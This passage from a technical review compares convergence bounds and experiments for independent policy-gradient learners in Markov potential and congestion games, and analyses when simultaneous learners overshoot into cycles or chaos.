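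For natural policy gradient, the factor 1/c may overstate the number of steps needed. In the two-action example, that number grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. The single-agent bound that Zhang and colleagues quote, of order 1/((1 − γ)²ε), does not include c or a mismatch coefficient. With several agents, however, they observed that natural policy gradient stalled where c was close to zero, so some dependence on c may be unavoidable.

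A log-barrier removes c from the bounds by keeping every probability away from zero. Zhang and colleagues then obtain bounds that scale as NK²/ε² for the plain gradient and NK/ε² for the natural gradient. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for the plain gradient, which applies to the best iterate. For the shared-reward game, their theorem sets the barrier's strength at about 0.00025 and gives a bound of 7 × 10¹⁹ iterations. Sun and colleagues object that weakening the barrier enough to approach an exact Nash policy brings the rate back to 1/ε².

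### Convergence without a rate

*Last-iterate* convergence means that the joint policy itself settles at a Nash policy, which is usually what users of these algorithms want. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* proves this for natural policy gradient with a small, fixed step size, but does not bound how long convergence takes.

The proof starts from the fact that the agents' separate natural gradient steps amount to one natural gradient step on Φ. If the steps are small enough, Φ never falls, and the agents approach the fixed points of the update. At a fixed point, every action has either zero probability or zero advantage. Some fixed points are not Nash policies, because an agent may have reduced the probability of a better action to zero.

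If the agents converged to such a point, then near that point the neglected action would have a positive advantage large enough for every update to raise its probability. That probability would still be positive, because it started positive and a multiplicative update never makes a positive probability zero. A positive probability that keeps rising can't converge to zero, so the agents can't converge to such a point.

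The theorem requires a step size below (1 − γ)³/(27N²K²M′), where M′ is the largest ratio between the shares of time that two joint policies spend in the same state. In the shared-reward game this limit is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. The paper's experiments used a step size of 0.0001, about 500 million times the limit.

Chen and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for plain softmax policy gradient, also without a rate. They assume that every agent's scores converge. If the limits had to be finite, the theorem would exclude all the deterministic Nash policies that agents reach in the test game, because a deterministic policy requires an infinite difference between scores.

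The theorem for natural policy gradient has a more restrictive assumption, that the fixed points are isolated, meaning that each has a neighbourhood containing no others. Zhang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Alatur and colleagues make the same assumption for natural policy gradient without a barrier, and they use it to conclude that c stays above zero.

Some ordinary congestion games violate this assumption. Suppose three drivers choose between two identical roads, each with a delay of n when n drivers use it. If one driver always takes road A and another always takes road B, the third has a delay of 2 on either road, so any division of her time between them is a fixed point. All of these fixed points are Nash equilibria, so the drivers lose nothing by ending at any of them, but the proofs don't cover the game.

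The original test game, which has weights of 1 to 4, has the same problem. If three agents are at A and four are at C in the safe state, the eighth agent earns 4 whether it joins A or goes to D alone, and the game stays in the safe state either way. Every mixture of the two choices is again a fixed point, but none is a Nash policy.

The direct-policy theorems don't require isolated fixed points. According to Alatur and colleagues, the entropy-regularised method of Cen and colleagues doesn't require them either. But Cen and colleagues' result covers only one-shot games, and its bound is of order 1/ε⁴.

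### How a gap between actions gives order 1/ε

In the two-action example, a natural gradient step raises the agent's value by ηδp times its Nash gap. If δ and p both stay above fixed positive levels, each iteration raises the value by at least a fixed fraction of the gap, rather than a multiple of its square. The gaps then have a finite sum, so their average over T iterations shrinks like 1/T.

If δ is tiny, the gap can be small even if the agent takes the worse action most of the time, and a natural gradient step updates the two actions almost equally. If δ is sizeable, a small gap means the agent rarely takes the worse action, and each step removes a steady share of the remaining gap.

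Sun and colleagues extend this reasoning to many agents. They compare what the agents would gain from one natural gradient step with what they would gain from switching fully to their best responses, holding the other agents' policies fixed in both cases. They prove that one step achieves at least a fraction

1 − 1 / (c(exp(ηδ) − 1) + 1)

of the larger gain, which is roughly cηδ when ηδ is small. Here δ is the smallest difference, over agents, states and iterations, between the value of the best action and that of the next best. The agents move simultaneously, so they don't realise the whole gain from a step. But in a one-shot game with a step size of 1/(2√N), the potential still rises by at least half of it. Adding up the iterations gives

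average Nash gap ≤ (2φ/T) · (1 + 2√N/(cδ))

The bound is weak because it depends on δ. In the road game, a driver is indifferent between A and B when each of the other two takes A with probability 5/6. If their probabilities cross that point during learning, δ passes through zero and the bound becomes useless, even if nothing unusual happens to the drivers.

Sun and colleagues therefore assume only that the difference approaches a positive limit δ* as the agents settle. It then stays above δ*/2 after some finite iteration T₀, and the fast rate applies from there, but the theorem gives no way to calculate T₀. For the iterations before T₀, the proof assumes the largest possible Nash gap. In the shared-reward game, each of these iterations adds 1,000 to the number of iterations required.

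Whether δ* is positive depends on the equilibrium. It is positive in the original road game, since every driver strictly prefers her road when two use A and one uses B. With two identical roads, δ* is zero because the two drivers who share a road would have the same delay on the other. For the four-and-four split in the test game with a penalty of 20, the smallest difference is 10, between an agent's reward at C and the reward it would get alone at B. If rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, δ* is about 0.2. With that value and the other quantities from the shared-reward game, the bound is about 2 × 10⁹/c + 1,000T₀.

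Sun and colleagues report that in a game with random shared rewards, the difference came close to zero in some iterations without slowing the agents down, then settled at a positive value. Alatur and colleagues call the result asymptotic because it takes effect only after an unknown time, whereas their own bound holds from the start.

Order 1/ε is the best possible for an average of Nash gaps. Even if the agents reached an exact Nash policy after one update, the initial policy's gap would still add a term proportional to 1/T to the average. A faster rate would have to be for the last or the best iterate.

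### From N agents to √N

When all agents update at once, each bases its step on policies that the others are also changing. Alatur and colleagues split the resulting change in the potential into the gain that the agents would expect if the others' policies stayed fixed, and an error caused by the others' updates. The step size must be small enough for the gain to outweigh the error, so a better estimate of the error allows larger steps and a faster rate.

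The proof for projected Q-ascent bounds the change in the other agents' joint behaviour by adding up the individual changes. If each of N agents shifts probability h to another action, the total is Nh. This is accurate near the corners of the simplex, because when N agents with deterministic policies each start to deviate with a small probability h, the chance that at least one deviates is about Nh. The resulting step size is proportional to 1/N when all agents have the same number of actions.

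For natural policy gradient, they measure the changes by KL divergence. The divergences of independent agents add up, and Pinsker's inequality bounds the change in joint behaviour by a multiple of the square root of the total. If every agent changes by the same amount, the joint change therefore grows like √N. Tossing N slightly biased coins instead of fair ones has an effect of this size. The moves for which Nh is accurate have a very large KL divergence, and natural policy gradient avoids them. It can therefore use a step size proportional to 1/√N. Its bound is

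T = 12 φ² κ̃ √N / ((1 − γ)⁴ c ε²)

With 100 times as many agents, this bound is 10 times as large if c stays the same, while the bound for projected Q-ascent is 100 times as large. But c may well fall as the number of agents grows, because more agents can then change another agent's best action during the run.

The new bound depends on the number of actions through c, although the number doesn't appear in the formula and Alatur and colleagues also describe the bound as independent of it. If an agent starts with equal probabilities for K actions and only one is best, that action has probability 1/K, so c is at most 1/K. The bound then grows at least in proportion to K, as the bound for projected Q-ascent does.

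In the shared-reward game, the bound for natural policy gradient is about 7 × 10¹¹/c, compared with 2 × 10¹⁴ for projected Q-ascent. The natural policy gradient bound is lower when c is above about 0.004. Agents that start with equal probabilities for the four facilities begin at 0.25, so c can fall by a factor of almost 70 before the natural policy gradient bound becomes the higher one.

### Which bounds can we compare?

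The table gives the results in a common notation. M is the largest value of 1/d(s) over all joint policies and states, and is 200 in the shared-reward game. The entries for Leonardos and colleagues and for Ding and colleagues use the conversions by Zhang and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues. The last column uses each theorem's exact constants where available.

| Method | Order of the bound | Isolated fixed points needed | Guarantee | Shared-reward game |
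|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected policy gradient (Leonardos and colleagues) | φNKM² / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | No | Best iterate | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Projected Q-ascent (Ding and colleagues) | NKM⁴ / ((1 − γ)²ε²) | No | Average | – |
| Projected Q-ascent (Alatur and colleagues) | φ²NKM / ((1 − γ)³ε²) | No | Average | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Softmax policy gradient (Zhang and colleagues) | φNKM² / ((1 − γ)⁴c²ε²) | Yes | Average | – |
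| Softmax policy gradient with log-barrier (Chen and colleagues) | φNK²S²M² / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | No | Best iterate | 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Natural policy gradient (*Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games*) | No rate | Yes | Last iterate | – |
| Natural policy gradient (Zhang and colleagues) | φ²NM / ((1 − γ)³cε²) | Yes | Average | – |
| Natural policy gradient (Alatur and colleagues) | φ²√N M / ((1 − γ)³cε²) | Yes | Average | 7 × 10¹¹/c |
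| Natural policy gradient (Sun and colleagues) | φ²√N M / ((1 − γ)²cδ*ε), after T₀ | Yes, and δ* > 0 | Average | 2 × 10⁹/c + 1,000T₀ |

Each entry in the last column is an upper bound on the iterations needed, and the agents may need far fewer, so the column does not rank the algorithms. The entries for natural policy gradient by Zhang and colleagues and by Alatur and colleagues describe the same update. A better estimate in the proof reduced the bound's dependence on the number of agents from N to √N and also justified a larger step size. Likewise, the log-barrier has the largest number in the column even though it is meant to prevent the worst delays.

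Bounds also depend on how the agents take turns updating. In each round of the procedure Chen and colleagues analyse, every agent uses natural policy gradient to approximate a best response to the others' fixed policies, and only the agent with the largest gain keeps its new policy. As with Rosenthal's drivers, every move raises the potential, here by more than ε/2, so the number of moves is limited. For the shared-reward game, this takes at most 2,000 rounds of 400,000 steps, or 8 × 10⁸ steps in total. The bound contains neither c nor M and doesn't require isolated fixed points. But the agents must compare their gains after every round, so they are no longer learning independently.

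Even the powers of 1 − γ are hard to compare across papers, because they depend on which mismatch coefficient is used. In the shared-reward game, M is about D/(1 − γ), so M²/(1 − γ)⁴ is about D²/(1 − γ)⁶. Alatur and colleagues list the result of Leonardos and colleagues with a coefficient of the same kind as D and (1 − γ)⁴ in the denominator. The theorem in Leonardos and colleagues has (1 − γ)⁵ there, and Φₘₐₓ can contribute a further 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the listed bound and the theorem can therefore differ by a factor of up to 10,000.

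Alatur and colleagues' comparison of their own two bounds is the fairest, because both bounds concern the average gap in the same class of games and come from similar proofs. It suggests that KL geometry scales better with the number of agents, provided that c doesn't become too small. It doesn't show that projected Q-ascent needs a number of iterations proportional to N, because that would require a lower bound.

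A lower bound for plain softmax policy gradient supports ranking it below direct policies in the worst case. Li and co-authors give an example in which it takes exponential time, even though the gradients are exact and the mismatch coefficient is moderate. The bound for projected policy gradient is polynomial in that coefficient, in the numbers of states and actions and in 1/(1 − γ), so direct policies avoid this failure. The example doesn't show how direct policies compare with natural policy gradient, the softmax method that most of these papers recommend.

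## Which parameterisation is faster in experiments?

Sun and colleagues compared four update methods on the two-state test game, and both softmax methods converged faster than both direct ones. Natural policy gradient with softmax policies was the fastest, followed by softmax policy gradient. The direct methods were projected policy gradient and projected Q-ascent.

Sun and colleagues' results rank the methods by speed but don't show how many times faster one is than another. They plot the L1 distance between the agents' current and final policies, and they give no iteration counts in the text. How much the ranking tells us about parameterisation depends mostly on how they chose the step sizes.

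### One-sided tuning

At equal step sizes, the direct policies should have been faster. If an agent starts out equally likely to choose each of the four facilities, the first step of softmax policy gradient is a sixteenth as long as that of projected policy gradient. This fraction varies with the policy but never exceeds a quarter while the direct policy stays inside the simplex. From the same start, the first step of natural policy gradient is a quarter as long as that of projected Q-ascent, if both updates leave out the factor 1/(1 − γ).

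Softmax policy gradient almost certainly overtook the direct methods because it used a much larger step size. Sun and colleagues chose the softmax step sizes by grid search, trying a range of values and keeping the best, but kept the step sizes from earlier papers for the direct methods. The original experiment used a step size of 0.0001, and softmax policy gradient would need 0.0016 just to match the length of its first step.

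Searching for a step size was reasonable, because one that suits probabilities doesn't carry over to scores. But the direct methods should have had the same search, which would probably have helped them. In the original experiment, agents with random learning rates of up to 0.0005 converged sooner, but at 0.001 convergence became unreliable. Tuning could plausibly have made projected policy gradient a few times faster, though probably not ten times. Projected Q-ascent may have gained less from tuning, since Ding and colleagues had already used larger rates for it.

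The L1 distance also slightly favours softmax policy gradient. Near a deterministic equilibrium, the probability that a softmax agent gives to its worse actions shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of iterations. If the run stops at iteration T and the final policy serves as the reference, the measured distance at iteration t equals the true distance to the equilibrium multiplied by 1 − t/T. The measured distance is therefore half the true distance halfway through the run, and a tenth of it at 90% of the run. For a direct policy that has reached the equilibrium exactly, the measured distance equals the true distance.

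Another reason natural policy gradient's first place is weak evidence about parameterisation is that its KL geometry doesn't depend on storing scores. Only softmax policy gradient's second place bears on the choice between scores and probabilities, because softmax and projected policy gradient both follow the ordinary gradient in Euclidean geometry. It is also the result that depends most clearly on the larger step size.

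### Two direct methods can be far apart

Speed can vary a lot even when the parameterisation stays the same. In another experiment on the test game, *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* compares projected policy gradient with its own Frank-Wolfe method, both of which store probabilities. Over 150 iterations, the Frank-Wolfe agents settled much faster and learned the same division as in the original experiment.

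Projected policy gradient again used the original step size of 0.0001, while Frank-Wolfe used 0.1, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. With a step size of 0.1, a Frank-Wolfe agent moves a tenth of the way towards the action that currently looks best, regardless of the size of the costs. Once that action stops changing, the distance to it falls by 10% per iteration, from 3 to 0.03 in 44 iterations. A projected step is proportional to the costs, so dividing all costs by 100 would make it 100 times shorter but leave the Frank-Wolfe step unchanged. A value of 0.0001 that worked for the rewards in the original game may therefore be a poor choice for the costs in this version.

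The Frank-Wolfe step size is also much larger than the paper's theorem prescribes. The theorem's step size depends on the probability of the game ending at each step. The paper gives this probability as 0.99, which is presumably the probability of continuing, since otherwise nearly every episode would end after one step. With an ending probability of 0.01, the prescribed step size starts at about 0.0001 and then shrinks, so 150 iterations would move a policy only about a tenth of a percent of the way to its target. The fast curve shows that Frank-Wolfe works well with a step size about 900 times as large as the theorem's first one, but projected policy gradient was not tested with a similarly enlarged step size.

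In their traffic model, Liu and colleagues found projected gradient faster than the method of successive averages, a close relative of Frank-Wolfe that traffic planners have long used. The method of successive averages mixes the current policy with the best response to it, usually giving the best response a weight of 1/k at update k. Both methods converged, but projected gradient reduced the remaining gaps more quickly. A third method, greedy policy iteration, failed to converge.

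The different step rules probably explain much of the reversal. With a constant step of 0.1 towards a fixed target, about a ten-millionth of the initial error remains after 150 iterations. With weights of 1/k, an error made in an early update still has a weight of about 1/150 after the same number of iterations. The order of the methods changes between the two experiments even though none of them uses softmax policies. A difference in speed between one direct method and one softmax method can therefore come just as easily from the step rule as from the parameterisation.

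### Regularisation in a three-agent game

Sun and colleagues left regularised methods out of the test game but included them in a smaller one, in which three agents share a randomly generated reward. The regularised methods did well at first, but levelled off without reaching the exact Nash policy, which unregularised natural policy gradient did reach.

The theory predicts the levelling off, because regularisation slightly changes the agents' target. The early lead is harder to explain. If the agents start with equal probabilities, neither entropy nor a log-barrier affects the first update, because both terms are already at their maximum. Any advantage must therefore come later, perhaps because regularised agents can switch more quickly when the other agents' behaviour changes which action is best.

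For a user who needs only a modest Nash gap, the early part of the curve matters more than the end. The test game experiments left out the regularised methods, which might have been the quickest softmax variants to reach a rough equilibrium. The results also don't show how much final accuracy these methods would lose in a game with changing states.

In the same three-agent game, Sun and colleagues tracked the two constants in their convergence bound. The first, c, is the smallest probability placed on a currently best action. The second, δ, is the smallest lead of a best action over the next best, and it came close to zero without slowing the agents down.

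An agent's best action can change when δ passes through zero, and c then falls sharply if the agent almost never plays the new best action. A small δ is therefore mainly a sign that c may soon drop.

A near-tie does little harm by itself, as the two-action example with a single agent shows. Suppose the agent uses natural policy gradient with a step size of 0.1, starts with equal probabilities, and must reach a Nash gap of at most 0.01. The second column gives the number of iterations this takes. The third gives the number until the agent takes the better action 99% of the time, which is what an L1 curve would show.

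| Difference in value, δ | Iterations to a Nash gap of 0.01 | Iterations to a probability of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | 46 |
| 0.1 | 220 | 460 |
| 0.046 | 279 | 999 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 4,596 |

The Nash gap takes longest to fall to the permitted gap when δ is about 4.6 times that gap. With a smaller δ, the agent loses less by choosing the wrong action, and at δ = 0.01 its initial policy is already within the permitted gap. The L1 distance, however, converges more and more slowly as δ shrinks. A method can therefore look slow on an L1 curve because its agents take a long time to settle on one of several actions that are almost equally good.

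### Softmax tables and neural networks

Chen and colleagues measured the Nash gap itself, in a coordination game for two, three or five agents. Each agent has a local state, 0 or 1, and chooses action 0 or 1. Its next local state matches its action with probability 0.9. All the agents receive the same reward, so this game has an exact potential, unlike the test game. The reward is 3 if they are all in state 0, 2 if they are all in state 1, and at most 1 if they are divided. With five agents, four in the same state are enough for the reward of 3 or 2.

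The experiments compared three softmax methods with a separate score for every state and action: softmax policy gradient, natural policy gradient, and a version of natural policy gradient in which only the agent with the largest gain keeps its new policy. All three used exact gradients, a discount factor of 0.95 and a step size of 0.1, and each was run from ten random initialisations. Natural policy gradient reduced the Nash gap fastest, followed by the version with one mover at a time, then softmax policy gradient. The ranking was the same for the share of the best possible group value that each method achieved.

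The single-mover version wastes computation by design, because every agent makes K updates per round but only one agent's updates are kept. Chen and colleagues tried K = 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and the best value was 50 with two agents and 5 with three or five. With five agents and K = 5, the agents compute 25 updates per round and discard 20 of them.

Even with the common step size of 0.1, softmax policy gradient and natural policy gradient take steps of different sizes, and this difference makes the two-agent result more convincing. In this paper's version of the updates, softmax policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the action's probability and by the expected discounted number of visits to the state. If two agents choose evenly between their actions, these two factors multiply to 2.5, so softmax policy gradient changes the agents' scores 2.5 times as much as natural policy gradient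 does. The ratio is 1.25 with three agents and about 0.3 with five. Softmax policy gradient therefore takes the longer steps near an even start in the two-agent game, yet Chen and colleagues still rank it last.

Softmax policy gradient falls behind natural policy gradient because the ratio of their update sizes differs so much between states. If the five agents mostly choose action 0, the state in which all five are at 1 hardly ever occurs after the first step. If an agent is still undecided in that state, softmax policy gradient changes the agent's scores there about 64 times less than natural policy gradient does. The five-agent game has 32 joint states, and an agent with a table of scores has to learn what to do in each of them separately.

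Chen and colleagues also replaced the tables with small neural networks. Each agent's network takes the joint state as input and has two hidden layers, followed by a softmax over the two actions. Over 20 random initialisations, networks trained by ordinary policy gradient did much better than tables trained the same way, in both speed and group value. Early in training, they also achieved a higher group value than tables trained by natural policy gradient, which overtook them later. With five agents, the best network used a log-barrier and the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size of each weight, but it still ended well below natural policy gradient with tables. The log-barrier helped the networks more than it helped the tables, and reduced the networks' final Nash gap.

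The game's structure and the networks' weight sharing probably both contributed to the networks' advantage over softmax policy gradient with tables. An agent's next local state depends only on its action, and always choosing action 0 is best for the group in every joint state. A network shares weights between states, so what it learns in common states carries over to rare ones. Weight sharing would help less in the test game, because agents there have to crowd together in one state and spread out in the other.

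The second feature is again step size, because the same nominal step size can move a network's policy much further than a table's. When an agent stores a score in a table, a gradient step changes that score by the step size times its gradient. In a network, the score depends on many weights and the step changes all of them, so the change in the score is also multiplied by the sum of the score's squared derivatives with respect to the weights, which can be far greater than 1.

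These experiments are good evidence that natural policy gradient is faster than softmax policy gradient. They included no direct method, so they don't show how projected Q-ascent would have compared.

### How to separate the causes

Four updates are enough to separate parameterisation from geometry, provided that we compare the right pairs.

| Pair of methods | What differs |
|---|---|
| Projected policy gradient and softmax policy gradient | Parameterisation: both take Euclidean steps, one in probabilities and the other in scores |
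| Projected Q-ascent and natural policy gradient | Geometry: Euclidean distance or KL divergence between policies |
| Projected policy gradient and projected Q-ascent | Whether frequently visited states get larger updates |
| Natural policy gradient with stored scores and with stored probabilities | Nothing, apart from rounding errors |

The last pair is a check on the program. If its two curves differ, the code contains a mistake or the two versions use different step sizes.

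Each method should get the same search over step sizes, with the same number of trials. A fair grid might have 15 values from 0.00001 to 100, each about three times the one before. Experimenters would choose the best value for each method on one set of random starts and report its speed on another. They should also publish the results for the whole grid, since a method that works over a wide range of step sizes is more useful than one slightly faster at a single value.

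The starting policies also matter. The main weakness of softmax policy gradient is that it is slow to recover an action it has nearly abandoned, and this is hard to see when all actions start with equal probability. Some runs should therefore start with every agent at the same facility and only a small probability of choosing another. The direct methods might well be faster in those runs.

Speed should mean the number of iterations until the Nash gap falls below a chosen level and stays there. The test game is small enough to measure this and to give every method exact action values, which removes sampling noise from the comparison. Each iteration then requires about a million evaluations of joint choices. Testing four methods with 15 step sizes and 50 starting points takes 3,000 runs. If each run lasts 1,000 iterations, an ordinary computer could finish them all within hours or days.

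Instead of using a grid search, experimenters could take the step sizes from the theorems of Alatur and colleagues, who report no simulations. For a game of this size, the two methods' step sizes differ by a factor of about 23. Starting from equal probabilities, the first step of natural policy gradient would then be almost six times as long as that of projected Q-ascent. With equal step sizes, it would be a quarter as long. Which method moves further at the start of learning therefore depends on the convention for step sizes.

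A comparison using these step sizes would still be incomplete, because they come from worst-case proofs for games with an exact potential. Each might be far from the best value for the test game, and they might be off by different factors. Testing them would be a useful second experiment alongside the search.

Some recent studies use better measures of progress. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) studies games with so many agents that each responds mainly to the average behaviour of the rest. Its experiments include route choice in Zurich, with real traffic data, and access to the Tor communication network. They track the largest gain any agent could make by deviating and the distance to an equilibrium policy. This distance is informative because it is measured from an equilibrium, not just from the policy where the run ended.

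Using a second measure can reveal when the first is misleading. In their traffic experiments, Liu and colleagues track a "Q-gap" alongside the change in policies. For the method of successive averages, they ignore the Q-gap after the first update, because that update produces a deterministic policy, whose Q-gap is zero even if the policy is far from equilibrium. The Nash gap avoids this problem because it includes what an agent could gain from actions it never takes.

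A later experiment on the test game also favours natural policy gradient, under harder conditions. In *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, the rewards and transition probabilities shift in response to the agents' policies, as when an AI assistant gradually changes what its users want. The study compares projected Q-ascent, a direct method, with two softmax methods, natural policy gradient with and without a log-barrier. The shifts disrupted learning less with the natural gradient methods. Since natural policy gradient and projected Q-ascent differ in geometry, this result supports KL geometry more than softmax scores.

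## When do simultaneous learners overshoot?

Simultaneous learners overshoot when each responds to a difference in payoffs as if no one else would, and their combined response reverses the difference. The swings may die out, settle into a cycle or become chaotic, depending on the step size, the number of agents and how steeply payoffs fall with crowding. Convergence theorems require very small steps, which prevent overshooting, but most experiments use far larger ones.

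### Two equal roads

Suppose 1,001 drivers choose between two identical roads, and the delay on each road equals the number of drivers on it. All the drivers follow the same policy of taking road A with probability x. If x is 0.6, a driver expects a delay of 601 on A and 401 on B, so every driver shifts towards B. A small shift narrows the gap in delay, but a large one makes B more crowded than A, and every driver shifts back at the next update.

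For two roads with expected delays C_A and C_B, the natural policy gradient update is

x ← x · exp(−ηC_A) / [x · exp(−ηC_A) + (1 − x) · exp(−ηC_B)]

The update is simpler in terms of the log-odds λ = log(x/(1 − x)), which are zero at the even split. With N drivers, the expected delays differ by (N − 1)(2x − 1), so

λ ← λ − a(2x − 1), where a = η(N − 1)

Near the even split, 2x − 1 is about λ/2, so each update multiplies λ by 1 − a/2. If a is below 2, the imbalance shrinks without changing sides. If a is between 2 and 4, the imbalance changes sides at every update but still shrinks. If a is above 4, it changes sides and grows. For 1,001 drivers, the even split therefore loses stability at η = 0.004. The table shows the percentage of drivers on road A for three step sizes.

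| Updates | η = 0.001 (a = 1) | η = 0.003 (a = 3) | η = 0.005 (a = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 55.1 | 45.2 | 35.6 |
| 2 | 52.6 | 52.4 | 70.0 |
| 3 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 24.0 |
| 4 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 81.0 |
| 5 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 16.1 |
| Eventually | 50 | 50 | 85.5 and 14.5 in turn |

In the last column, the average delay ends up about 50% higher than at the even split.

The same step size can be safe for a small population and unsafe for a large one. With 2,001 drivers, a step of 0.003 gives a = 6, and the drivers cycle. Measuring the delays in seconds instead of minutes would multiply a by 60.

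Learners overshoot in this way only if crowding lowers their reward. In the café example, crowding raises the reward, so the sign of the update reverses and each step multiplies a small imbalance by 1 + a/2. The friends all move towards the same café and never reverse direction.

### Cycles and chaos

Early results for multiplicative weights were encouraging. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) studied the limit of infinitely small steps. According to Michou and colleagues, they found that the agents approach a set of weakly stable equilibria, which are pure for generic congestion costs. Randomised versions of the update also reach pure equilibria with high probability if the steps are small enough.

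The first example in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, by Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017), has two agents and two equal roads, with each road's cost equal to half its load. The step size is η = 10, which makes a equal to 5, as in the last column of the table. They prove that when both agents start with the same policy, the agents converge to a two-step cycle from almost every such policy.

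In the second example, one road's cost is 1.4 times the other's at the same load, and η is 40. The agents' shared policy can then follow a three-step cycle. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, this implies that there are cycles of every length, and uncountably many starting policies whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close to one another and then separate. Under this property, called Li–Yorke chaos, a stable cycle may still attract almost all starting policies, so typical behaviour need not be erratic.

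The step sizes in these examples are very large. With costs between 0 and 1, two agents cycle on equal roads only if η exceeds 8. At η = 8, a cost difference of 1 changes the odds between two actions by a factor of almost 3,000 in a single update.

With many agents, much smaller steps are enough to cause overshooting. *The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies a continuum of drivers choosing between two roads and proves that, for any fixed step size, the equilibrium becomes unstable once traffic is heavy enough. If the roads are equal, almost every starting point then leads to a two-step cycle, and the average cost approaches twice the optimum as traffic grows. If they are unequal, heavy enough traffic produces Li–Yorke chaos. Shrinking the step over time doesn't help if the population grows fast enough to offset it.

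Even then, the average share of traffic on each road converges exactly to its equilibrium value. This is because each update changes the log-odds in proportion to the difference between the current share and the equilibrium share. Since the log-odds stay bounded, these differences must average to zero over time.

But drivers incur delays day by day, and averages hide the daily swings. In the last column of the table, each road eventually carries half the traffic on average, so a driver who always took A would have an average delay of 501. The learners average about 750 because each day most of them are on the crowded road. An experiment that reported only time-averaged policies would show a perfect equilibrium.

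Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, extend the instability to methods in which each agent minimises its total past cost plus a penalty on its policy. Multiplicative weights is the case where the penalty is negative entropy. For penalties that become infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, they find chaos in every two-road game of this kind that isn't fully symmetric, once traffic is heavy enough.

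They also found games in which a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist. Small disturbances die out, but a population that starts far enough from equilibrium never settles. Checking stability near the equilibrium, as in the calculation above, is therefore not always enough to rule out chaos. Bielawski and colleagues argue that large steps are realistic for people, citing studies in which subjects learned much faster than standard theory allows.

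### Agents that differ can escape

The two-agent cycle exists only if both agents have exactly the same policy. At a = 5, identical agents cycle forever. Suppose instead that, with the same step size, one agent starts with a 0.86 probability of taking road A and the other with 0.85. At first their probabilities rise and fall together, but the difference between them grows. After six updates, one takes A 99.7% of the time and the other 0.2%, so they have almost reached a pure equilibrium.

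Michou and colleagues show that the potential's curvature in the direction in which all agents shift together grows in proportion to N − 1, so large populations overshoot. Agents drift apart because the potential curves downward as they become less alike, as in the three-driver game.

In a large population, though, the drivers' policies separate slowly because each driver barely affects the delays. With 1,001 drivers and η = 0.005, a small difference between two drivers' log-odds takes about 1,900 updates to grow tenfold, and with a continuum of drivers it doesn't grow.

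Differences between drivers also make overshooting less likely. If half the drivers take A 90% of the time and the other half take it 10%, a given difference in delay moves less traffic. The even split then remains stable until a reaches about 11 instead of 4.

### Steeper costs

The losses can be much larger when delays rise steeply with traffic. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) considers two identical roads whose delay is the p-th power of the amount of traffic. Here a is about ηNᵖ. The even split loses stability at a = 2ᵖ⁺¹/p, and above that almost every starting point leads to a two-step cycle. As a grows, the average delay approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum, or 16 times when p = 4.

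This is the worst possible outcome. With all the traffic on one road, each driver's delay is Nᵖ, compared with (N/2)ᵖ when traffic splits evenly. The only equilibrium in this game is optimal, so the entire loss comes from failing to reach it.

The result assumes a continuum of drivers who share one policy, know the delay on both roads and never reduce their step size. The factor 2ᵖ is a limit that no finite step size reaches. Piliouras and colleagues call the outcome a "chaotic attractor", although they prove convergence to a regular two-step cycle. The shared policy may be the least restrictive assumption, since they cite later work in which groups with different starting points and learning rates still behave chaotically.

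Drivers can keep overshooting even below the threshold, where the theorem guarantees only that the even split survives small disturbances. For p = 4, the threshold is a = 8. At a = 7, drivers who start with 60% on road A settle at the even split, but drivers who start with 80% on A end up alternating between about 94% and 6%, with an average delay 11.5 times the optimum. Stable cycles of this kind exist once a exceeds about 6.6, so ordinary multiplicative weights can also have a stable equilibrium that it never reaches from many starting points.

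Piliouras and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable step size would make the drivers converge quickly, but object that independent agents could not find it because it depends on the total traffic and on p. For p = 4, doubling the traffic multiplies a by 16. This objection is serious if the model is meant to describe real drivers, but in a simulation the experimenter can lower the step size when the agents' preferred action changes at every update.

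### Projected updates also cycle

Most of these results apply directly to natural policy gradient, because it is the multiplicative-weights update. But direct policies overshoot too. On two equal roads, projected Q-ascent multiplies the distance from the even split by 1 − a at each step, so the split loses stability at a = 2, compared with a = 4 for natural policy gradient.

With 1,001 drivers and η = 0.003, natural policy gradient settles (see the table). Under projected Q-ascent, the share of drivers on A goes from 60% to 30%, then to 90%, 0% and 100%, and keeps alternating between 0% and 100% forever. The swings span the full range because a direct policy can give an action a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

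For softmax policy gradient, the limit is a = 8. The three methods' limits of 2, 4 and 8 are inversely proportional to how far each method moves from an even policy at the same η. So near an even split, each method overshoots when a single step changes the probabilities too much, and none is inherently more stable than the others.

The methods differ more when the equilibrium is lopsided. At an even split, natural policy gradient tolerates steps twice as large as projected Q-ascent does. When 90% of drivers use one road at equilibrium, it tolerates steps more than five times as large, because its KL geometry shortens the steps near the edge of the simplex.

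Bielawski and colleagues' results exclude the Euclidean penalty, so they left open whether projected methods can become chaotic. Piliouras and colleagues construct an example in which they do. One road has a constant delay of 2/3. The other road's delay rises gently until that road carries 70% of the traffic, and then more than seven times as steeply. With a step size of 1, the second road's share of the traffic can go from 0.1 to 0.7 to 0.9 and back to 0.1, a three-step cycle that again implies Li–Yorke chaos. The share never reaches 0 or 1, so the projection plays no part. In this example, the drivers converge at any step size below 0.4.

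### How cautious are the theorems?

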